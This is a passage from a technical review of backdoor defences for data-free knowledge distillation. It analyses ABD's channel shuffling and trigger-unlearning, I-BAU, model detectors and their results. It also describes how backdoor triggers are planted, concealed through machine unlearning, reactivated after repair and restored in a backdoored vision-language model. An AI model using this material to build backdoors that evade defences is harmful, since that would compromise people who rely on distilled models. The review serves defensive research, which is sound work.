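Shuffling is random, and some shuffles fail to separate triggered images from clean ones. The defender has no triggered images to test a shuffle on, so the check has to be indirect. Hong and colleagues first run ordinary data-free distillation and save some of the surrogate images (50 batches for ZSKT, 100 for OOD patches). They then make a candidate shuffle by reordering the channels in the last five convolutional layers of the WideResNet, which form its final stage, and score the saved images with the shuffled model.

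The check looks for a small group of images with unusually low scores. If μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation, the "tail ratio" is the share of images that score below μ − 3σ. Hong and colleagues accept a shuffle if this ratio is above 0.02. In a normal distribution, only about 0.13% of values lie that far below the mean (their figure of 0.3% counts both tails), so the threshold requires about fifteen times as many. If eight tries produce no suitable shuffle, they distil in the ordinary way and rely on Self-Retrospection late in training to remove any backdoor the student has learned. The example in their published code runs the search once, during set-up, before adding the suspicion term to the loss.

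They chose the threshold by making 20 shuffles for each of two poisoned teachers, one with BadNets (grid) and one with the Trojan watermark. For each possible threshold, they checked how many shuffles passed and how well those shuffles detected triggered images. At 0.02, detection was good and 22% passed, so a defender would need between four and five tries on average. If each try has an independent 22% chance, all eight fail with probability 0.78⁸, or about 14%, and the defender gets no Shuffling Vaccine.

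That estimate is uncertain because it comes from so few shuffles. If the true pass rate were 12%, the chance of eight failures would rise to 36%, and if it were 32%, the chance would fall to about 5%. Hong and colleagues also needed the real triggers to measure detection, and these two triggers appear most often in their later tests. The same threshold may work less well for a trigger that wasn't used to choose it.

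The check can also fail when many surrogate images are suspicious. No distribution can have more than a tenth of its values at least three standard deviations below the mean, because a large group of low scores pulls the mean down and widens the spread. Suppose a fifth of the images had the same low score and the rest had the same high score. The low group would lie exactly two standard deviations below the mean, so the tail ratio would be zero and the defender would reject a shuffle that had separated the images perfectly. The opposite error is also possible, because undecided images could create a tail without any backdoor.

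Even so, selecting a shuffle seems better than taking the first one. When Hong and colleagues tested shuffling alone with selection turned off, the Trojan watermark had a 57.0% ASR.

If the Shuffling Vaccine lowers clean accuracy too much, they restart distillation without it. This step seems to conflict with their threat model, which rules out the labelled test images the user would need to notice the drop. Without those images, the user would have to accept the loss without knowing its size.

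### Triggers in many channels, ordinary images in few

The method is most likely to miss a backdoor that doesn't depend on a few strong channels. Yu, Fang and colleagues' plots of the features just before the final layer suggest that such backdoors exist. Triggered and clean images formed separate groups in some poisoned models but overlapped in three others. Even with the same attack, Blended, the groups were separate in a ResNet-18 but overlapped in a GoogLeNet. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which can hide a difference in a single channel, but they are still a reason not to assume that every backdoor looks like BadNets in a ResNet.

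Attackers can also try to create this overlap. The Adaptive-patch attack, which Yu, Yin and colleagues included in their tests, splits the trigger into pieces so that triggered and clean images produce similar features. Nobody appears to have tested the Shuffling Vaccine against it.

Planting several backdoors at once is another way to involve more channels. In Cai and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the AUC for detecting a poisoned model was 0.978 with two target classes, 0.981 with three, 0.902 with four and 0.770 with five. Much of this decline probably occurs because their detector looks for a class that differs from the majority, and with five targets out of ten there is no clean majority. ABD scores images one at a time, so it wouldn't have this problem, but Hong and colleagues tested only one trigger per teacher and left defending against several to future work.

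Shuffling is also likely to flag a harmless image when the teacher relies on one strong feature to recognize it. Networks often learn such shortcuts, for example identifying a bird by the sky behind it. A picture that is mostly sky might keep its label after shuffling for the same reason that a triggered picture does. The generator would then avoid such images, or the student would learn less from them, and either would lower clean accuracy.

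Traffic signs may be especially prone to this. Hong and colleagues suggest that networks trained on GTSRB encode its simple features sparsely, which would make clean images behave more like triggered ones. Cai and colleagues' detector did do worse on GTSRB, where its AUC with BadNets and a ResNet-20 was 0.880, compared with 1.000 on CIFAR-10. But the datasets also differ in number of classes and images per class, so sparse clean features are only one possible cause.

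### Shuffling as a detector in later work

Cai and colleagues tested their detector on seven combinations of attack, dataset and network, with 25 poisoned and 25 clean models in each. Its AUC ranged from 0.880 to 1.000. Two older methods did far worse on the same models. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger for every class, scored between 0.314 and 0.669. STRIP, which mixes inputs together and checks whether the prediction stays fixed, scored between 0.442 and 0.706. The shuffling detector classified 330 of the 350 models correctly with the threshold that gave the highest total accuracy. A user who doesn't know which models are poisoned couldn't choose the threshold that way, so 330 is somewhat optimistic.

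*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much worse result, an average AUC of 0.469, slightly below guessing. But the backdoors were concealed during the test. The attacker adds triggered images to the training set, some with the target label and some with the correct label. The correctly labelled images cancel the effect of the others, so the finished model mostly ignores the trigger. Later the attacker asks the model's owner to delete the correctly labelled images, as privacy laws may allow, and the backdoor becomes active.

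With small-patch triggers and ordinary retraining, the ASR was between 0.5% and 5.1% before the deletions and between 78% and 94% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues applied the shuffling detector only before the deletions. They suggest that detectors in general need a high ASR to work and expect existing methods to be usable again once the backdoor is active, but they did not measure this. The 0.469 is therefore good evidence that shuffling misses concealed backdoors, but little evidence about active ones. The concealed case is less urgent for distillation, since a teacher that doesn't respond to the trigger has little backdoor behaviour for a student to copy. It would matter if the owner later processed the deletions and someone relied on the earlier check when distilling the updated teacher.

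Cai and colleagues' detector needs a dataset in which some images contain the trigger, but the user doesn't have to know which images they are or what the trigger looks like. Zhang and colleagues also write that shuffling requires prior knowledge of the trigger, which overstates this requirement. However, ABD's user doesn't have even such a dataset.

The Shuffling Vaccine can also fail on active backdoors. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) reports attack success rates of 99.8% and 100% for students distilled with CMI and shuffling alone from teachers trained to behave differently on unfamiliar data.

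Newer detectors don't need a dataset. HTell, by Yu, Yin and colleagues, sends random vectors through a model's final layers and flags the model if the responses favour one class too strongly. In their largest test, it caught 99.0% of 4,850 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. DFBScanner, by Yu, Fang and colleagues, inspects only the weights and biases of the final layer. It caught 97.2% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged just under 1% of clean ones.

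Neither result shows how channel shuffling would compare. It was not among HTell's seven rivals, and Yu, Fang and colleagues group it with methods that need data or gradient-based optimisation. Some of HTell's rivals did poorly on a benchmark covering four datasets and many kinds of attack. Two recent data-free detectors, FreeEagle and MM-BD, each caught only about 35% of poisoned models, and a third, BARBIE, caught 88% but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. Cai and colleagues tested shuffling on only three main attacks, so its accuracy might also fall on a wider range.

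Yu, Yin and colleagues set HTell's thresholds using 85 clean and 485 poisoned models, with separate settings for each network design. A user with an unusual teacher would need to train a similar collection of models or rely on settings chosen for other designs. HTell and DFBScanner also judge a whole model and its likely target class, not individual images. A user with other teachers to choose from could use either method to reject a suspect teacher before distillation, but someone who has to use a particular teacher would still need a way to keep the backdoor out of the student.

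## Synthesising a suspected trigger from the student and unlearning it

If the Shuffling Vaccine misses a trigger, or the defender finds no usable shuffle, the student may learn the backdoor during training. Self-Retrospection, the second part of ABD, looks for the backdoor in the student instead of the teacher. It searches for one pattern that greatly changes the student's outputs across a batch of images, then trains the student to respond less to it. If the pattern resembles the real trigger, this training should also weaken the backdoor.

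Hong and colleagues adapted this approach from Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), which Zeng, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021). I-BAU needs clean images, so Hong and colleagues excluded it from their setting. Self-Retrospection keeps most of I-BAU's optimisation procedure but uses surrogate images and no labels.

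### One search and one update

Hong and colleagues write the task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\big(S(x_i|\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta|\theta)\big).$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the surrogate images in a batch, δ is the candidate pattern and ε limits its size. The inner maximisation searches for the pattern that changes the student's outputs most on average, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep even this change small.

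Suppose the student gives an image probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three classes. A pattern that shifts them to 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 produces a divergence of about 0.04, while one that shifts them to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 produces about 2.46. Averaging the divergence over the batch favours patterns that work on many images. A pattern that causes the larger shift in nine images out of ten scores about 2.2, compared with about 0.25 for one that causes it in a single image out of ten.

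The formula contains no target class, because the defender doesn't know it. A pattern that pushes images into several classes can therefore score as highly as one that pushes them all into one.

For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the ordinary distillation loss.
2. Fill δ with random Gaussian noise.
3. Take about ten gradient steps that change δ to increase the average divergence in the formula above.
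4. Estimate how δ would change if the student's weights changed, using five rounds of an iterative solver.
5. Use this estimate to compute the gradient of the unlearning objective, add it to the gradient of the distillation loss, and update the student's weights once.

δ must start at a random value because, when it is zero, the two outputs are identical and the divergence is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so gradient steps would not change δ. I-BAU can start from zero because it uses a different loss. Hong and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, has no step that keeps δ within the limit ε, so in practice the number and size of the gradient steps may limit how large δ gets.

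Self-Retrospection runs only near the end of training, for the last 800 batches with ZSKT and the last three epochs with CMI or OOD patches. (Hong and colleagues describe one ZSKT run as using it for the last five epochs, which may be the same period counted differently.) Starting late makes sense because a student that hasn't yet learned the backdoor contains no trigger to find. It also limits the computation spent on repeated searches. With the BadNets (grid) trigger, Hong and colleagues found that ZSKT with ABD took 1.03 times as long as ZSKT alone.

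### Why the pattern's dependence on the weights matters

The algorithm finds δ by following gradients through the student, so δ depends on the student's weights. An update that treats δ as fixed leaves out this dependence. The full gradient, called a hypergradient, has a direct term for the weights' effect on the loss with δ held fixed and an indirect term for their effect through δ.

A small example shows the difference. Let single numbers θ and δ stand for the weights and the pattern, and let the loss be

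$$g(\delta,\theta)=\theta^2\delta-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2.$$

With θ = 1 and δ = 0, the slope of g with respect to δ is θ² − δ = 1. One step of size 0.5 takes δ to 0.5. For any other θ, the same step would give δ = 0.5θ², so at θ = 1, δ changes at a rate of dδ/dθ = θ = 1. The hypergradient is

$$\underbrace{2\theta\delta}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\,(\theta^2-\delta)}_{\text{through }\delta}=1.0+1\times 0.5=1.5.$$

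Substituting δ = 0.5θ² into g confirms this, since g becomes 0.375θ⁴, whose slope at θ = 1 is 1.5. Treating δ as fixed would give a slope of only 1.0.

If the search had reached the exact maximum at δ = θ² = 1, the factor θ² − δ would be zero and the indirect term would vanish. More generally, by Danskin's theorem, the direct term is the whole gradient at an exact inner maximum. Ordinary adversarial training relies on this. But ten steps from random noise will rarely reach the best possible pattern, so the indirect term still matters.

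Zeng and colleagues avoid differentiating through every search step, which would mean keeping all the steps in memory. They use a formula that gives the rate of change of δ at a point where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}.$$

In the example this gives 2 instead of 1, and the total becomes 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0. That happens to be the exact gradient at the true maximum, even though the search stopped halfway to it. Five rounds of the solver, with the same step size of 0.5, give a total of about 1.97.

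The estimate is so accurate because g is quadratic in δ. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, and the formula strictly applies only where the slope is zero, a point that optimisation over δ doesn't reach if it stops early. Zeng and colleagues justify the approximation by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate inaccurate estimates of curvature. Their theoretical bound on the error assumes a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

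The I-BAU experiments don't isolate the effect of the indirect term. They compared I-BAU with a simpler method that alternates between finding a universal pattern and training against it. Over 20 runs, the simpler method reduced the ASR slowly and erratically, while I-BAU was steadier. But the simpler method also built its patterns differently, by adding together perturbations found for each image, which could partly cancel out. Some of I-BAU's advantage may therefore come from its better search for patterns.

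### I-BAU, the original method

I-BAU repairs a finished model that someone else has poisoned. The defender has the model and a small set of correctly labelled clean images, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big),$$

where f is the poisoned classifier, yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, C limits the size of the pattern and L is the cross-entropy loss. The search looks for one pattern that makes the model get the correct labels wrong, and the update trains the model to give those labels with the pattern present. Ordinary adversarial training instead finds a separate perturbation for each image.

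Neural Cleanse and similar methods usually assume that an attacker targets only a few classes. I-BAU doesn't need this assumption because it runs a single search instead of one for each class.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on eleven attacks. For the seven main attacks, they used a small convolutional network, poisoned 20% of its training data and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from above 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 2.5 percentage points. On traffic signs, all seven attack success rates fell to about 5% or less.

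The CIFAR-10 figures depend partly on when Zeng and colleagues stopped I-BAU, which runs in rounds. They reported its results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective rival method. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't give an ordinary user a rule for when to stop.

In a harder test, one CIFAR-10 model contained seven triggers, each with a different target class. I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. It needed more than 200 rounds, whereas one round was usually enough for a single trigger and target.

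I-BAU also worked with only 100 clean images, reducing the Trojan watermark's ASR from nearly 100% to 4.0%, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse and two other defences left the ASR above 97%. DeepInspect, which trains a generator to produce triggers, reached a lower ASR of 1.1%, but accuracy fell to 69.5%. Neural attention distillation reached 5.8%, but accuracy fell to 36.1%. Zeng and colleagues ran this comparison with only one trigger, which their method found easily.

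They also give a theoretical reason why a small clean set should be useful. Because the same pattern applies to every image, they can treat it as a few extra parameters of the model and bound the error on new images. The bound tightens as the clean set grows. In a ResNet-18 test, the gap between the error on the images used for unlearning and the error on new images shrank from 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images to 0.35 with 5,000.

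### What changes without labels or real photographs

Surrogate images have no correct labels, so Self-Retrospection compares the student's output on each altered image with its output on the unaltered one. This makes the method usable without clean data, but it also allows a useless solution.

A student that gives the same probabilities for every image satisfies the unlearning objective perfectly. Adding a pattern never changes its output, so the divergence is zero for every δ. I-BAU rules this out by using labels, because a classifier that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image.

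In ABD, the distillation loss also penalises a constant student. If the teacher is almost certain about an image's class, the constant student's KL divergence from the teacher is also close to 2.30. The distillation gradient therefore pushes the student to give different outputs for images that the teacher assigns to different classes. This protection depends on the surrogate data, because if the teacher gave nearly the same probabilities for every surrogate image, a constant student would satisfy both parts of the objective.

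The distillation loss can also work against the unlearning. If a surrogate image resembles the trigger, the distillation gradient still trains the student to copy the teacher's response to it. Such an image is also of little use in the search for the trigger, because adding the trigger to an image that the student already assigns to the target class hardly changes the output. The student may therefore relearn part of the backdoor in the same update that is meant to remove it. Hong and colleagues add the two gradients with equal weight and don't report testing other weightings.

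Surrogate images may also lead the search to the wrong pattern. On ZSKT's high-frequency textures, the real trigger might disturb the student less than another pattern that has little effect on photographs. I-BAU's theoretical bounds don't cover this case, because they assume that the unlearning and test images come from the same distribution. I-BAU's success with 100 clean photographs therefore doesn't show that thousands of synthetic images would work as well.

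### What the search assumes about triggers

Taken literally, Zeng and colleagues' formula adds the same pattern to every image, and the search can find the trigger only if no other pattern within the size limit disturbs the model more. The formula therefore assumes more about the trigger than a limit on its size, which Zeng and colleagues describe as the only assumption.

The size limit, C, is fairly easy to set. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the Trojan watermark had an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) of 8.7. I-BAU worked well on traffic signs when C was larger than this, and raising C further had little effect on clean accuracy. They therefore recommend a generous limit. This may be riskier on surrogate data, though, because it also allows more patterns unrelated to the backdoor.

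Many triggers don't add a fixed pattern to the image. A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so the change depends on the original image. An additive pattern can imitate a black-and-white patch if the software clips pixel values to the valid range, because adding a large positive value turns any pixel white and adding a large negative value turns it black. No single additive pattern can imitate WaNet's warping, which changes each image differently. Other attacks generate a separate trigger for every image or work only on images from one class.

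The four remaining attacks in Zeng and colleagues' tests include examples of each kind. All results are for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | How it departs from one shared additive pattern | Clean accuracy before and after I-BAU | ASR before and after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic replacement | Replaces the whole picture with a cartoon cat | 83.8% → 82.1% | 100% → 0% |
| WaNet | Warps the picture | 94.4% → 92.9% | 99.6% → 10.8% |
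| Input-aware | Generates a different pattern for each image | 87.3% → 86.5% | 99.2% → 9.6% |
| Hidden trigger | Aims to move images from one class to another | 73.4% → 84.6% | 89.0% → 11.1% |

I-BAU evidently doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger exactly. This may be because the pattern it finds activates some of the same internal features as the real trigger, so training the model to ignore the pattern also weakens its response to the real trigger.

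Training on clean, labelled photographs might also explain part of these results. It probably doesn't explain the results for the seven main attacks. Fine-pruning also retrains the model on clean images, after removing neurons, and it left six of those attacks with ASRs above 89% on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues didn't report a similar comparison for the four attacks in the table. They also used a learning rate of 0.1 for semantic replacement but 0.0001 for WaNet, and a defender who didn't know the attack might not choose suitable settings. Hong and colleagues didn't test Self-Retrospection on any of these four attacks, so it could do worse on them without clean photographs.

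The most doubtful assumption is that the trigger is the strongest pattern. Even clean networks have universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many images, and the search can't distinguish these from a planted trigger. When Hong and colleagues used Self-Retrospection alone, the ASR of the BadNets (grid) backdoor fell only to 76.2%, from 87.8% without any defence. They explain that the trigger wasn't the noise that most affected the student's predictions, so the search was less likely to produce it. A trigger can thus be useful to an attacker without being the strongest pattern the search can find.

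Repeated updates should help, because once the student has learned to ignore one pattern, the next search may find another. This may be why I-BAU eventually removed seven triggers from one model. Zeng and colleagues noticed that I-BAU found the Trojan triggers sooner than the others, and suggest this is because attackers optimise those triggers to produce a strong response. Similarly, Self-Retrospection alone reduced ASR further for the Trojan watermark than for BadNets (grid). But Self-Retrospection runs for only a few hundred batches with ZSKT, or three epochs with the other methods, so it might end before the search finds a weaker trigger.

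Attackers could exploit this by choosing a trigger that is reliable but unremarkable, or by adding a second, stronger trigger as a decoy. A defender with the original training data, which ABD's user doesn't have, could avoid the problem by looking for poisoned images instead of synthesising a trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a model to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and use it to identify the poisoned images.

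### Backdoors that return after unlearning

The model may retain much of what it learned about the trigger even when the ASR falls close to zero. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by trying to restore backdoors that five defences had apparently removed. The defences included I-BAU and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger and then trains the model to correctly classify images containing it.

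Min and colleagues retrained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which only a few contained the trigger. All five defences failed this test. The ASR rose by about 82 percentage points on average for one of the best defences and by about 85 for another. Clean models retrained the same way kept a low ASR, so the few triggered images weren't enough to create a new backdoor, and the repaired models must have kept some trace of the original.

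But unlearning can last if the defender knows the trigger. When Min and colleagues trained poisoned models on images containing the real trigger and their correct labels, the ASR stayed low after the same retraining. They found that this moved the weights further from those of the poisoned model than the other defences did. Their own defence aims to produce a similar shift using reconstructed triggers. It computes each update at a point partway back towards the poisoned model, so that the repaired model ends up further away. This kept the ASR low in their retraining tests.

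An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor in a repaired model without retraining it. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) compared the activity of backdoor-related neurons before and after various defences. On a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the original poisoned model scores 1, many repaired models still scored high even when their ASR was nearly zero. Zhu and colleagues then made small changes to the original trigger and found versions that worked on the repaired models. One of their attacks needs only the model's output scores, and another develops the new trigger on similar models that the attacker has repaired.

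Small changes to an image can also fool a model that has never had a backdoor, so a successful altered trigger doesn't always show that an old backdoor survived. Min and colleagues developed an attack that slightly perturbs triggered images to imitate the effect of retraining, but their first version also fooled clean models. They had to penalise the attack for fooling clean models before they could treat it as evidence of a returning backdoor.

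The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. As few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR after either of two pruning defences. A third defence, which removes certain directions from the model's weights, slowed the backdoor's return but didn't prevent it.

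A backdoor can also return without an attacker's help. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, observed that later fine-tuning often partly restores a backdoor that a model has unlearned. This matters for distilled students because users may well fine-tune them for a particular task.

These experiments concern repaired models, not students distilled with ABD, but Self-Retrospection has some of the same weaknesses. It uses an approximate trigger and runs briefly on a student that has already learned the backdoor, so the student's weights may not move far. The Shuffling Vaccine tries to stop the student from learning the backdoor, so it could leave less to restore. Two students with the same ASR could therefore carry different risks if one never learned the backdoor and the other unlearned it. Hong and colleagues measured ASR only with the original triggers and without further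 training, which can't distinguish between these two cases. Retraining both students on a few triggered images, as Min and colleagues did, would compare them directly.

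## What the two parts achieve together, attack by attack

ABD may use the Shuffling Vaccine, Self-Retrospection or both to protect a student. Hong and colleagues tested the complete defence on ten attacks, two datasets and three distillation methods. It reduced the ASR whenever the student had clearly inherited a backdoor, though in the worst case the student still assigned a third of triggered images to the target class. It also lowered clean accuracy by several points, even when there was no backdoor to remove.

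### When each part runs

Hong and colleagues set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Make or obtain some surrogate images and use them to test up to eight shuffles of the teacher.
2. If a shuffle passes, distil with the Shuffling Vaccine until a chosen point late in training. If all eight fail, distil in the ordinary way until the same point.
3. Finish training with Self-Retrospection, if the user has switched it on.

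When no shuffle passes, Self-Retrospection is the student's only protection, so the user has to switch it on. When a shuffle does pass, the instructions are less clear. The main text lets the user decide whether more security is worth losing more accuracy. In the experiments, Hong and colleagues activated Self-Retrospection "if the clean accuracy drops lower than 5%" with shuffling. They probably mean a drop of less than five points, which would leave room for a second defence to lower accuracy further. The appendix's restart rule covers the opposite situation, a drop that is too large. On their conference poster, Hong and colleagues say only that Self-Retrospection runs when the search fails or the user asks for it, and that it lowers accuracy by an average of 5%.

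The published results don't fit any of these rules well, so someone trying to follow the same procedure would have to guess which one to use. Four of the ten students in the main comparison had shuffling alone. Compared with undefended students, they lost 2.9 points of accuracy for BadNets (sq), 3.4 for the ℓ0-invisible trigger, 5.7 for the sinusoidal signal and 11.3 for the ℓ2-invisible trigger. The BadNets (sq) and ℓ0-invisible students should have had Self-Retrospection if a drop of less than five points activates it, and the other two should have had it if a drop of more than five points does. The appendix's rule would also suggest restarting the student that lost 11.3 points.

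### Ten attacks with ZSKT

For the main comparison, Hong and colleagues distilled each poisoned CIFAR-10 teacher in three ways, using ZSKT, ZSKT plus ABD, or 10,000 clean images, a fifth of the original training set. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and ASR, both in percent. An asterisk marks students that had the Shuffling Vaccine but not Self-Retrospection.

| Attack | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD | Clean images |
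|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (grid) | 71.9 / 96.9 | 68.3 / 0.7 | 74.6 / 4.3 |
| Trojan 3x3 | 80.9 / 96.8 | 71.7 / 33.3 | 72.9 / 1.7 |
| Trojan WM | 82.7 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 22.5 | 77.5 / 11.1 |
| Blend | 77.0 / 74.4 | 71.5 / 23.1 | 78.0 / 4.3 |
| Trojan 8x8 | 80.5 / 57.2 | 75.2 / 9.3 | 72.6 / 17.8 |
| BadNets (sq) | 80.8 / 37.8 | 77.9 / 1.9* | 76.2 / 9.1 |
| Clean-label | 76.8 / 17.5 | 67.4 / 10.2 | 69.4 / 2.1 |
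| ℓ0-invisible | 72.8 / 8.3 | 69.4 / 0.0* | 79.2 / 3.7 |
| ℓ2-invisible | 82.0 / 0.3 | 70.7 / 1.9* | 77.2 / 1.2 |
| Sig | 77.9 / 0.0 | 72.2 / 0.0* | 77.4 / 0.0 |
| Mean | 78.3 / 48.3 | 72.3 / 10.3 | 75.5 / 5.5 |

Copies of Hong and colleagues' paper differ on the Trojan 8x8 results. In the copy used for the table, the ABD student has 75.2% accuracy and a 9.3% ASR. In another copy, those figures belong to the clean-image student, and the ABD student has 72.6% accuracy and a 17.8% ASR. Using that copy's figures would raise ABD's mean ASR from 10.3% to 11.1%, which hardly changes the overall result.

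ABD did best against BadNets (grid), where it lowered the ASR from 96.9% to 0.7% and accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. The resulting ASR was lower than that of the student trained on clean images.

Trojan 3x3 is also a small patch and transferred just as well, but ABD left its ASR at 33.3% and lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. Accidental errors would explain an ASR of only about 3%, so the trigger must cause most of the 33.3%. That may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 70% of the time.

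Hong and colleagues don't explain why the two patches fared so differently. Perhaps no shuffle passed the check for the Trojan 3x3 teacher, so its student had only Self-Retrospection. A missing asterisk shows that a student had Self-Retrospection, but not whether it also had the Shuffling Vaccine. Other tests confirm that the BadNets (grid) and Trojan watermark students had both parts, but nothing confirms this for the Trojan 3x3, Blend, Trojan 8x8 or clean-label students.

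Hong and colleagues say that ABD reduces the ASR below 30% for most triggers. It did so for nine of the ten, but Blend and the Trojan watermark still worked on more than a fifth of images. The mean of 10.3% also understates the danger, since it counts every attack equally and three of the triggers had an ASR below 10% without any defence. For the six triggers whose ASR exceeded 30% without a defence, ABD reduced the mean from 76.2% to 15.1%. An attacker who knew these results would choose Trojan 3x3, so its ASR of 33.3% with ABD is a better guide to the risk than either mean.

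Students trained on clean images had a lower mean ASR than ABD's students and were 3.2 points more accurate on average, so anyone who can obtain 10,000 trustworthy images of the right kind would usually do better to distil on those. Hong and colleagues describe ABD's accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary distillation. That is fair for the Trojan watermark and BadNets (sq), where the ABD student was slightly more accurate, but less fair for the ℓ0-invisible trigger, where it was 9.8 points less accurate.

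### The cost when there is no backdoor to remove

A user can't tell whether a student has inherited a backdoor, so they have to apply the defence in either case. The ℓ2-invisible trigger shows how much accuracy they can lose by doing so. The undefended student had an ASR of only 0.3%. ABD reduced its accuracy from 82.0% to 70.7%, which means 1,130 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images, and provided no extra security against this trigger. The ASR rose to 1.9%, though accidental errors could explain all of that increase.

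Hong and colleagues call some loss of accuracy the "essential cost" of suppressing backdoors. They argue that without data from the original distribution, it is hard to tell which features serve the ordinary task and which serve the backdoor. This is plausible, but the loss didn't grow with the amount of backdoor removed. ABD lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points for the six triggers that transferred at more than 30%, and by about 7.5 points for the four that transferred weakly or not at all. With so few attacks, the difference could be chance. Still, much of the loss seems to come from ABD interfering with training in general, for example by steering the generator away from harmless images whose labels happen to stay the same after a shuffle.

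The ℓ2-invisible and sinusoidal results also raise a doubt about the check on shuffles. These students had the Shuffling Vaccine, so if Hong and colleagues applied the check in these runs, a shuffle must have passed it, which requires an unusually large group of suspicious surrogate images. Yet ordinary distillation on ZSKT's images transferred almost none of either backdoor. The suspicious images may therefore be harmless, in which case a shuffle passing the check doesn't show that the student needs protection.

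Hong and colleagues report no test of ABD on a teacher without a backdoor. This omission is important because most teachers that people download are probably clean, so whether it makes sense to use ABD routinely depends on how much it lowers the performance of students trained from clean teachers. The ℓ2-invisible and sinusoidal results are the nearest substitute, and they suggest a loss of roughly 6 to 11 points. Users could avoid much of this loss by using ABD only on teachers that a data-free detector such as HTell flags.

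### Deeper teachers and traffic signs

Hong and colleagues also tested ABD with more accurate CIFAR-10 teachers and on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. The student was always the same small WideResNet, about 0.2 MB. The cells again give clean accuracy and ASR, and an asterisk marks results from shuffling alone.

| Test | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40-layer teacher, BadNets (grid) | 84.2 / 4.6 | 76.9 / 10.7* | 72.0 / 4.7 |
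| CIFAR-10, second teacher, Trojan WM | 87.6 / 54.5 | 82.9 / 5.8* | 71.2 / 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, 16-layer teacher, BadNets (grid) | 87.0 / 99.5 | 78.4 / 13.0 | 89.8 / 0.3 |

With the 40-layer teacher, ABD lowered the student's accuracy by 7.3 points and more than doubled the ASR of BadNets (grid), from 4.6% to 10.7%. At this accuracy, accidental errors would account for only about 2.6%. The increase might be random variation, since two sets of undefended runs with the 16-layer BadNets (grid) teacher differ by more than nine points. Even so, it's hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' statement that ABD effectively defends ZSKT in all the cases in this comparison.

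The Trojan watermark result is much better. Shuffling alone reduced the ASR from 54.5% to 5.8%, about the same as for a student trained on clean images, and produced a student that was 11.7 points more accurate than that one. Hong and colleagues suggest that a deeper teacher may pass on ordinary knowledge more reliably than a small set of clean images does. If that holds for other deep teachers, a user could get better accuracy with ABD than with 10,000 real photographs, which would make ABD more attractive than the main comparison implies.

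On traffic signs, ABD reduced the ASR from 99.5% to 13.0% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The remaining 13.0% is still far above the roughly 0.5% of images that accidental errors would put in the target class, given 43 classes. The student trained on clean images had a much lower ASR and much higher accuracy.

Hong and colleagues point out that this reverses the pattern for I-BAU, the method behind Self-Retrospection, for which CIFAR-10 was the harder dataset to defend. They attribute the reversal to the simple features of traffic signs, which they expect to make ZSKT rely more on triggers. But they tested ABD against only one trigger on this dataset and chose the temperature that gave the student the best clean accuracy, which ABD's intended user couldn't measure.

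### Other sources of training images

For CMI and OOD distillation, Hong and colleagues tested ABD on two triggers each, chosen from those that had transferred. The results show how ABD affects a strong inherited backdoor, but not how much it harms a student that inherited none. They also don't provide an average over attacks that can be compared with the one for ZSKT.

| Method and trigger | Accuracy without → with ABD | ASR without → with ABD |
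|---|---|---|
| CMI, Trojan WM | 89.1% → 79.8% | 99.0% → 8.0% |
| CMI, BadNets (sq) | 88.3% → 83.2% | 95.9% → 6.0% |
| OOD, Trojan WM | 82.3% → 62.3% | 100% → 21.8% |
| OOD, BadNets (grid) | 79.8% → 78.2% | 99.6% → 14.5% |

CMI produced the best students overall. Both had an ASR of 8% or less and were more accurate than any ABD student in the main ZSKT comparison. Hong and colleagues conclude that image quality matters for accuracy but not for security, because CMI's more realistic images still transferred both backdoors to the students before the defence was applied.

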